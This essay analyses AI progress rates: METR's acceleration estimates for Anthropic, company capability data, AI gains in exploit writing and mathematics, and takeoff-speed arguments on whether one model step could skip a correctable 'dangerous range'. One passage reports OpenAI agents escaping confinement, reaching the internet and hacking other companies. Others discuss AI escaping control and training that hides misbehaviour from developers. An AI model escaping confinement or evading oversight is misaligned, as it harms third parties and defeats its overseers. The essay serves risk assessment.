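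One of METR's two explanations is that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low. If the company was improving faster before October 2025 than its scores showed, some of the apparent acceleration comes from that underestimate, and the true acceleration is closer to 1.4.

Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. If OpenAI's scores were inflated while it held the record, and Anthropic's were not when it took over, the record would understate the progress made in between. For example, an OpenAI score three points too high in October 2025 would take three points off the following year's growth. In that case, the figure of 1.9 is the better guide because it compares Anthropic only with its own past.

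Apart from the measurement problems described in both explanations, some of the gap should appear even if every score is exact, because a company that starts behind the record has to catch up before it can raise the record. Suppose all developers gained 15 points a year until October 2025, and then Anthropic alone sped up to 29 points a year.

| Anthropic's starting distance behind the record | Time to catch up | Rise in the record over the year | Apparent acceleration of the industry |
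|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | None | 29 points | 1.9 times |
| 4 points | 3.4 months | 25 points | 1.7 times |
| 8 points | 6.9 months | 21 points | 1.4 times |

On Epoch AI's scale, Anthropic's best public model was three or four points behind the record in autumn 2025. Adjusting for this catch-up would reduce the 1.9 estimate to about 1.7, and METR's two explanations or chance would have to account for the rest of the gap. Chance could explain much of it, since the interval around 1.9 starts at 1.5. The comparison is therefore consistent with an industry curve that dilutes one developer's speed-up, but it can't show how much of the difference dilution caused.

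Whether a company's acceleration shows up in the industry curve depends on where that company starts. OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 did show up because, as nostalgebraist points out, it carried OpenAI into the lead, and the industry trend then became nearly the same as OpenAI's. METR finished its work at Anthropic eleven days before Fable 5.2 raised the record by five points. Someone who saw only the industry curve would have had much less reason to suspect anything.

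Unlike a record, a total starts to rise faster as soon as one of its components does, though only slightly at first. Todd gives the example of revenue, which has grown three- to fourfold a year at OpenAI and about tenfold a year at Anthropic. The combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, as Anthropic's share increased.

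### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets this threshold when two conditions hold. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from extra computing power or other inputs.

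METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it. Anthropic had also counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

The August risk report was more open about a speed-up. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version, which, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated an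 acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. These judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be reached before the risk is high.

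In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as evidence that the company had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, citing the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not say that its current models had already doubled the pace.

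Given METR's numbers, it is reasonable to distinguish observed from expected progress. The AECI estimate was slightly below two, and the share due to AI was lower still. METR also used a baseline that might have been unusually slow, while the policy requires the fastest sustained rate. But an expected doubling is enough under the policy, so models that customers had not seen put Anthropic over its own threshold.

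### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

Other companies have published evidence about their own progress, but most of it can't be set directly against METR's 1.9.

| Company | Measure | Result | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AECI score | Rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Ability of new models over time |
| Google DeepMind | Internal capability index | Rising at a steady rate | Ability of new models over time |
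| OpenAI | Research tasks agents finish unaided | 23% in March, 46% in October 2026 | Usefulness of AI to researchers |
| OpenAI | Pretraining loss | Falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 | Quality of base models over time |

Only the Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures measure roughly the same thing, but they come from different sets of benchmarks. They don't contradict each other, since one company can speed up while another doesn't.

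Decrypt reported Google DeepMind's October finding in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind's new Gemini 4 Argon model was above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause at Anthropic.

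A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Perhaps the effect had grown since October. AI could also contribute a lot without speeding up progress, if its help only makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

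OpenAI's figures on tasks come from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November, and cover tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

The success rate doubled in seven months, but research may not have gone twice as fast, because a researcher may save little time by delegating a job that fails half the time and needs checking when it succeeds. Staff may also have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Naam used the same OpenAI data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. From June to October, that length grew far more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's time horizons.

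The most dramatic speedup is in OpenAI's pretraining. The company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, records how well its base models predict unseen code from OpenAI itself. Two days later, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* used that data to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025. Ordinary scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

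gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that a backlog explains most of this. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding better methods. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the base model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then catch up on size as well, with several larger runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks METR should have addressed it as the default explanation.

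A backlog could produce a factor of seven even if the research did not accelerate. Suppose OpenAI's methods improved at a constant rate, but none of the improvements from 2024 and 2025 reached its base models until 2026. The loss would then show 24 months of progress in the 48 months from 2022 through 2025, and 33 months of progress (the missing 24 plus nine new ones) in the first nine months of 2026. The second rate is more than seven times the first. The assumption is extreme, since some improvements surely reached the models earlier, but it shows how misleading the ratio could be.

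OpenAI's finished models didn't speed up nearly as much. Its best ECI rose about 12 points in under seven months, from GPT-5.5 Pro in April to GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which is roughly 1.5 times the industry's recent pace. Changes to Epoch AI's method could account for about a point of that. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Another drop as steep as this year's would be much harder to explain without faster research.

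## How a step in general ability becomes a sudden change in one field

A company that speeds up its research gets larger or more frequent steps. A single step typically raises the success rate on a given task by a few percentage points, which most users would hardly notice. Under certain conditions, however, the same step takes a field from almost no successes to regular ones. Something like this happened in computer security and mathematics in 2026.

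### Why a step usually changes little

Rearranging METR's formula for the time horizon gives a model's chance of success on a task that takes people t hours:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies that β, the steepness of the curve, was roughly 0.6. On a 40-hour task, about a week's work for one person, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 33% chance of success. A model with twice the horizon would have a 42% chance.

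When the ECI began, one doubling of the horizon corresponded to about five points on the index. Claude Fable 5's gain over Anthropic's previous best public model was close to that, so the table shows roughly the effect of a gain that size.

| Task length for a person | Success with a 12-hour horizon | Success with a 24-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 87% |
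| 4 hours | 66% | 74% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 60% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 42% |
| 200 hours | 16% | 22% |

Each doubling multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure) by about 1.5, so it never raises the success rate by much more than 10 percentage points. Raising the success rate on the 40-hour task from 33% to 90% would take seven doublings, or two and a half years at 131 days each.

The last two rows go beyond what METR can measure reliably. METR (2026) doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only 31 of its 228 tasks are that long. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon may also be too high. Commenters on the blog post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that this horizon had jumped ahead while the 80% horizon stayed close to its earlier trend, and one noted that some METR staff suspected noise. If the true figure was 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, a doubling would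 raise success on the 40-hour task from 14% to 23%, which is still a gain of nine points, though from a much lower starting point.

An average over many tasks can hide a big change in one of them. GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks near its horizon and always failed on others. If other models are similar, a 10-point gain in the average could mean that models have gone from always failing to always succeeding on one task in ten, which would be a sudden change for someone whose job consists of one of those tasks.

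### Chains, contests and repeated attempts

Some jobs consist of many steps that must all succeed. If a job has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes the whole job 12% of the time. At 97% per step it finishes 54% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82% of the time. Someone who tested the steps separately would see only a slight improvement, even though the model had gone from useless to useful for the whole job.

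A chain magnifies a step in ability, but not every step becomes a sudden change. Going from 90% to 97% is more than a typical step. With Opus 4.6's β, one doubling of the horizon raises 90% to about 93%, which takes the whole job from 12% to 24%. Reaching 54% takes about three doublings.

Long tasks are chains too, but METR's curve is much flatter than a simple chain would produce. If every hour carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, doubling a 12-hour horizon would raise success on a 40-hour task from 10% to 31%. On METR's curve the increase is much smaller, probably because models can notice and repair many of their mistakes, and because some long tasks are easy for AI. Chains matter most in tasks where a single mistake ends the attempt.

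AISI, a British government body, tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a small, undefended corporate network. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. If the steps were equally hard and independent, which they surely aren't, those results would imply success rates of 98.4% and 96.3% per step. A difference of about two percentage points per step would then double the number of completed attacks. Ten attempts per model are too few to measure either rate well.

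Contests work differently, because only the difference between the two sides matters. Suppose two sides play 101 rounds, and whoever wins more rounds wins the contest. A side that wins 45% of rounds on average wins the contest about 16% of the time. If it improves to 55% of rounds, it wins the contest 84% of the time. An equally large improvement from 20% to 30% would leave it losing practically every contest. So a model can improve steadily for years without affecting who wins, and then reverse the result with one more step of the same size.

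Computer security has contests of this kind. After a software company publishes a fix, attackers can try to exploit the flaw on machines whose owners haven't installed it yet. If most owners take 30 days, cutting the time an attacker needs from 40 days to 20 lets the attacker reach most machines before they are fixed. Better AI may also help defenders, which is why Anthropic gave them Mythos Preview first. If both sides improve equally, neither gains an advantage.

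Where people can check an answer cheaply and try again, even a low success rate is enough. A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt succeeds at least once in n independent attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds on 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. It may therefore already be very useful to someone who can make 300 attempts, even though a score of 1% on an ordinary test looks like a failure.

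The change in a field becomes sudden when the gain in ability affects how many attempts people make. Suppose an attempt costs $20 and a success is worth $5,000. A model that succeeds 0.3% of the time costs about $6,700 per success, so nobody uses it. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time costs $4,000 per success, so it pays to run thousands of attempts. The success rate has less than doubled, but the number of successes goes from none to as many as people are willing to pay for.

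The $20 figure is realistic. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a thousand runs that searched for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Together, the runs cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen problems, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found that problem cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

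An AI that rarely succeeds can do more harm than good if its work is hard to check. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes AI-written bug reports from only a few months earlier as mostly "unwanted slop". The reports were easy to produce, but maintainers had to spend time finding out which were wrong. If each report takes an hour to check, finding a real bug takes an average of 20 hours when one report in twenty is real, but just over one hour when nine in ten are. Reliability also matters more where failure has serious consequences, such as in military operations, as a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noted.

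Repeated attempts also don't help with a problem that the model can never solve. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro twice on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, eight different problems in total. If it had been equally likely to solve each of the 48 problems, two runs should have solved about eleven different ones. Instead, it solved mostly the same few problems both times. A large jump is most likely when a new model can sometimes solve problems that earlier models never could, and its users can afford enough attempts to get a solution.

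### Exploit development in one generation

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to make that software do something its owner hasn't allowed. In early 2026, AI models were much worse at writing exploits than at finding flaws. Anthropic wrote in March that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but Mythos Preview's results the next month were very different.

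| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Crashes in the two mildest of five severity tiers, from about 7,000 starting points | 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete takeovers, the most severe tier of the same test | 0 | 10 |
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
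| Complete exploits on ExploitBench, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 21 |
| Successful exploits on ExploitGym, out of 898 flaws | 15 | 157 |

All six rows compare Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview, which were about six points apart on Epoch AI's scale by outside estimates. On the easier tests, Mythos Preview did somewhat better or about twice as well. On tests that required a complete exploit, it did at least ten times as well, or succeeded where Opus 4.6 never had. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained the model for this, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

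This pattern is what one would expect when each step of a task depends on the one before. ExploitBench divides the work of developing an exploit into 16 abilities, and a model has to combine many of them to take full control. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) found that all the models could trigger the flaws, but that models before Opus 4.6 got no further. Opus 4.6 made some progress on the next stage. Of the models tested, only Mythos Preview reliably got past the stage after that, where the browser's main defence stops an attacker. On full exploits, Opus 4.6 scored the same as a model that could do nothing, even though it had completed some of the steps.

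The rise from about 1% to 72% in the Firefox test exaggerates the change. Anthropic found that nearly every successful run used the same two flaws, so the 181 successes were mostly repeats. Mythos Preview could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably. That is still a large step, but it sounds much less dramatic. The test also left out some of the protections that a real browser has.

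To test Anthropic's claims, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. In general ability, the rough conversion used earlier puts the model only about 40 days ahead of the industry trend.

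Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so many more people were looking. Earlier models might have found the same flaws with the same budget. The developers of curl, a heavily checked program, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found only one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The surge in reported vulnerabilities seems to fit the repeat-and-check condition, with more attempts and easier checking adding to whatever the model itself contributed.

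One model generation accounted for most of the sudden change in exploit development. The field had already been advancing quickly. In February, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview went well beyond that trend, but how far beyond is unknown because the model completed all of AISI's longest tasks, which take only 12 hours.

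Part of the jump happened within one generation, between the early version of Mythos Preview and the version that partners received in April. The early version was about as good at security tasks as GPT-5.5. The April version was much better, and in 3 of 10 attempts it completed a second simulated attack that no model had completed before.

Anthropic's lead in the field was brief. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's finding that the two models were on a similar level. Epoch AI later clarified that this was true of the early version of Mythos Preview, and that the April version was well ahead of GPT-5.5 in exploit development. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The best result had risen from no complete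 exploits to 100% in about seven months, and a single model accounted for about half of that gain.

### Mathematics over several generations

The change in mathematics was at least as large, but it came over several model releases. FrontierMath Tier 4 tracks it with problems that can take a specialist several days and whose answers a computer can check. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5% when Epoch AI launched the test to 97.6% fourteen months later.

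| Date | Model | Score on Tier 4 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% | |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 150.3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 153.1 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 158.6 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 166 to 169 |

The scores aren't perfectly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that models got ten times as much room for their working from November 2025, and that two of the problems turned out to have errors. Astra's score comes from a revised version of the test. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems, which could have given its models an advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro doesn't seem to have benefited from this. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't,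 though with so few problems the difference may be due to chance.

Up to March, the scores rose about as fast as one would expect from general ability. In the figures used earlier to explain the ECI, the score on the whole of FrontierMath rose from 1% at ECI 130 to 25% at 150. On a curve of the same steepness, the 5.5 ECI points between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro should raise a score of 19% to 38%, which is what happened. A benchmark score that starts on the steep part of its curve can double in four months without any special cause.

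After March, mathematics scores rose more than the index would predict. The same slope predicts between 69% and 79% for Astra, which scored 97.6%. Corrections to the test may account for some of the difference, but OpenAI may also have improved its models more in mathematics, which suits reinforcement learning, than in other fields. The gap of 60 percentage points between the last two rows also covers more than one step, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in between.

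Progress on open problems was more abrupt. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked them by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. The recent pace is 16 times that of the best earlier year and more than 60 times the earlier average. Over the same six months, the best public ECI rose by about 12 points, which is less than twice its usual pace.

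The problems don't seem to have been the easy kind. Most of the AI results weren't counterexamples, which show that a conjecture is false and can sometimes come from a large search. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found almost the same share, 21%, among the 372 results OpenAI published in October.

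OpenAI's results also show how well mathematics fits the repeat-and-check condition. According to Leech and colleagues, 63% of the 372 results, or about 234, fully solve their problem. That is 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems the model tried. A human mathematician who solved 6% of the problems someone else chose would be extraordinary, and a model can work on all of them at once. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing power. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000.

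About 42% of these results were easy to check because they came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. For the others, experts have to read the argument, which takes much longer than producing it. A 6% success rate would have been of little use to mathematicians if they had needed to read thousands of failed attempts to find the successful ones.

Several generations of models led up to this. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics still challenged AI in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 models were solving problems meant for top experts. The first open problems solved with AI were mostly obscure. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025,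 though in some cases someone had only found an old solution. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, has since recorded a rise in the resolved share from 35.5% to 47.2%, but cautions that the dates don't show which AI model helped, if any.

Solutions to the famous problems followed within months. In August OpenAI announced results on ten open problems from an internal version of Astra. thezvi relays in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of computing power. Another unreleased OpenAI model produced the 372 results two months later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from Anthropic in November. A single exceptional training run can't explain results from two companies over four months.

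General progress explains part of the surge. While successes are still rare, each extra point of ability multiplies their number instead of adding a fixed amount. A 12-point gain would multiply successes by about eight, based on the FrontierMath slope. The rest of the surge probably comes from ability improving faster in mathematics than in other fields, and from the number of attempts, since nobody had ever set one expert to work on 4,000 open problems at once.

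Open problems are also a kind of contest, against every mathematician who has already tried them. People solve the problems within their reach, and the rest pile up just beyond human ability. AI could improve for years below that level without solving any of them, and once it got slightly past it, problems that had built up over several decades came within reach. If this explanation is right, the rate of famous results should fall when AI has worked through that backlog, even if the models keep improving at the same pace.

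## Whether one step can pass the whole dangerous range

In a step of about six points, Anthropic went from a model that almost never completed an exploit to one that often did. A step of that size might also take a developer past the whole dangerous range, from a model whose failures people can correct to one whose failures they can't. This is more likely if the step is larger or the range is narrower.

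### The chance of skipping the range

Suppose a developer's models are S points apart and the dangerous range is W points wide. Nobody knows where the range begins, so its lower end is equally likely to fall anywhere between one model and the next. The next model lands inside the range if it is less than W points above that lower end, which has a probability of W/S. So when S is larger than W,

chance of skipping the range = 1 − W/S

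When S is equal to W or smaller, the chance is zero, because the range doesn't fit between two models.

Nobody has measured W, the width of the dangerous range, so the value used here, 3 ECI points, is only an illustration. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 7.2 points above Google's previous best model, and a developer that always took steps of that size would skip the range 58% of the time. A developer that always took steps of 2.2 points, the average rise in the industry record, would never skip it.

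| Step between models | Range of 1 point | Range of 3 points | Range of 6 points | Range of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 points | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4.8 points | 79% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| 7.2 points | 86% | 58% | 17% | 0% |
| 12 points | 92% | 75% | 50% | 17% |

Whether one step can pass the whole dangerous range depends at least as much on the width of the range, W, as on the size of the step, S. If the range is 10 points wide, none of the recent steps by the three leading companies could have skipped it. If it is one point wide, even the industry as a whole would probably skip it.

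Step size doesn't change the average time a developer has a model in the range, which is the range's width, W, divided by the rate of progress. At 14 points a year, a 3-point range lasts 2.6 months on average. A developer that gains 7.2 points every 6.2 months will either have a model in the range for 6.2 months or, more often, skip the range. A developer that gains 2.2 points every 1.9 months will always have one or two models in the range, for a total of 1.9 or 3.8 months. Small steps ensure that the developer gets some practice, but only slower progress would increase the average amount.

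### What the formula leaves out

Real steps are unequal, and large ones matter more than their number suggests because they cover more of the scale. For a range that begins at a random point in a long climb, the chance of skipping becomes

(sum of S − W over all steps larger than W) / (sum of all steps)

A developer with steps of 2, 2, 2 and 10 points has an average step of 4. The simple formula gives it a 25% chance of skipping a 3-point range, but the true figure is 7/16, or 44%.

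The industry record also rose unevenly. A 3-point range starting at a random point in its climb between September 2024 and June 2026 would have fallen between two successive record-setting models about 12% of the time. Google's best score rose by 27.4 points over the same period, with 15.6 of those points coming from two steps, so a range of the same size would have had at least a 35% chance of falling within a single Google step.

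Whether a model falls in the dangerous range also depends on what its developer lets it do. A model that only answers questions may fail harmlessly, while hundreds of copies of it with access to the company's code could do irreversible damage. A developer can therefore enter the range without training a new model, by giving an existing one more permissions. After a large step, it can also give the new model few permissions at first and add to them gradually, which creates some of the intermediate stages that the training run skipped.

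Better monitoring can raise the top of the range by letting a company correct failures that it once could not. If this widens the range from 3 points to 5 before the next model arrives, the chance that a 7.2-point step skips it falls from 58% to 31%. But developers can also narrow the range from below by training away the visible misbehaviour of weaker models without removing its cause. The first serious failure will then come from a stronger model, closer to the point where nobody can correct it.

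### Yudkowsky's case for a narrow range

Much of Yudkowsky's argument is about W and would still apply if every step were small, though people often describe him as expecting a huge jump in ability. He does think that progress leaves room for large insights that are hard to predict. In their written dialogues of 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI would keep improving gradually. Yudkowsky expected a level at which "things go whooosh", as they did when humans emerged from earlier hominids.

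Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being hominids didn't travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. They argue that models too weak to be dangerous may never do anything unmistakably alarming, and that an AI strong enough to win won't make a clumsy attempt its developers can stop. If both claims are right, W is close to zero, and steps of two points would skip the range about as surely as steps of seven.

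This is why Yudkowsky believes that developers face a first critical try. However much they practise on weaker models, they can't really test whether their methods work on a model that could defeat them until they have built one.

Developers may also learn less from practice than other engineers do. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that NASA could learn from the disaster because it already understood almost everything about its spacecraft. AI companies don't understand their models nearly as well. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. So a developer could have several models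 inside the dangerous range and still be unprepared for models above it.

Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) use the board game Go as an example of a range that AI crossed quickly. According to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. Because Go is a contest, wins and losses exaggerate the gain in skill. The example is still relevant, since an AI that tried to escape its developer's control would also be in a contest.

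The events of 2026 count against the claim that weaker models won't do anything alarming. A post by Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents began to break out of their confinement in May, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. People stopped them, so at least for this kind of failure, there are models capable enough to fail seriously that people can still stop. Yudkowsky and Soares would still say that developers can learn little from these models about the ones people can't stop.

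### Christiano's slightly worse version

Christiano's argument in the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* is about S. For most things people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to make. If many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as useful, someone will build it first. So before anyone builds an AI that can take over the world, we should expect someone to build one that can almost do so, and before that a weaker one that is already very valuable. Yudkowsky and Christiano later published a transcript of Yudkowsky's running comments on the essay.

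The argument depends on competition. A newcomer with a good idea or a lot of money can leap ahead in a field with only a few people, but in a crowded field somebody has already tried most of the easy improvements. It isn't obvious, though, where a field begins and ends. Thousands of people work on AI models, while perhaps a handful work on the particular training method that will matter next. Start-ups also regularly beat large companies that had strong reasons to do the same thing first.

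Yudkowsky also doubts that a slightly worse version will have much effect, even if it exists. People may be able to find one in hindsight, but he argues that it may not have prompted "a boardroom decision to go all in" and spend $100 million on scaling up the AI. A company could still take a large step by spending far more on one system than anyone spent on the last.

The same question came up when Christiano debated readers about cars. Christiano thought that cars had replaced horses slowly, after a long period of bad cars, though he didn't claim to know the history well. A reader replied that the bad cars had attracted little investment and had barely affected the horse trade before cars suddenly became good enough. The owner of a horse business would have been surprised, however many bad cars had come before.

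Another reader pointed out that new algorithms can make a calculation enormously faster. Christiano guessed that big jumps made up only about 10% of the progress on algorithms for problems people care about, and fairly smooth improvement about 90%. This measures progress in ratios, so going from 2 to 4 times as fast counts as much as going from 10 to 20 times. He expected the share from jumps to be even lower for the problems people care about most. The reader cited sorting, where a good method is vastly faster than a simple one on a long list, but then conceded that performance mostly doesn't jump, because turning an idea into results takes time and money. Some doubt remained about the earliest stage, because Christiano had agreed that people often get from a new idea to a fairly good algorithm quickly.

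If the 10% figure holds for AI, and big jumps make up a tenth of total progress, then a dangerous range that starts at a random point has at most a 10% chance of falling entirely within one jump. But the 10% was an off-the-cuff estimate by someone who said they knew less about algorithms than the person asking.

Later in 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a possible counterexample. A system called EfficientZero had reportedly learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play, although DeepMind had already put a lot of work into the same problem. Yudkowsky thought this result, if true, flatly contradicted Christiano's view of modern AI. But he had trouble working out how many frames DeepMind's earlier system, MuZero, would have needed, so the size of the jump was unclear. In the same conversation, he noted another result as slight evidence for Christiano's view.

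Christiano allows for exceptions in which a new technology is much better than its predecessors from the start, because it has an enormous fixed cost, such as a large share of a country's economic output, and nobody can build a smaller version. Frontier training runs are expensive, but developers already train smaller models with the same methods. A step from one very large run therefore threatens Christiano's argument less than it would if nobody could test those methods cheaply.

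The bigger limitation is that Christiano's argument describes what the whole industry builds, so it doesn't imply that each company has a slightly worse version of its own best model. Google had no model scoring in the 7.2 points below Gemini 3 Pro, although OpenAI did. If Christiano is right about the industry but one company still skips the dangerous range, that company has to learn from a rival's failures.

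### How often past technologies jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) examined how common big jumps were in other technologies. The researchers collected records such as the tallest structure, the longest bridge span and the fastest Atlantic crossing, and calculated how many years early each new record came compared with the earlier trend. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

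They chose 38 trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and found that 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more. Twelve had a jump of more than a century that clearly broke from the earlier trend. Ten events caused all of these larger jumps, and the table includes six of those events.

| Event | Measure | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
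| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 years |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 years |

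On average, these very large, clear jumps made up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend and 14% of its total progress. By the same reasoning as for Christiano's 10%, a range that began at a random point in a typical trend of this kind would fall inside such a jump at most 14% of the time. The researchers picked trends that looked likely to jump, so they treat their results as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. The study gives some support to Christiano, because it suggests that a leap of a century or more ahead of everyone else would be unusual, though it has happened.

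But the study can't rule out a step large enough to skip the dangerous range, because it counts only jumps of ten years or more. At its current pace, the industry would cross a 3-point range in less than three months. AI Impacts would not have counted even the two-year jump that came with OpenAI's first reasoning models. It found no ten-year jump in the study's two AI trends, either in chess programs from 1984 to 2018 or when the neural network AlexNet won an image recognition contest in 2012, but both trends could have contained jumps of several years.

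It also measures only records, so it can't show how much a record-setting model improved on the same developer's previous model. Gemini 3 Pro would appear in such data as a rise of 2.8 points over the previous record, not as a rise of 7.2 points over Google's previous model.

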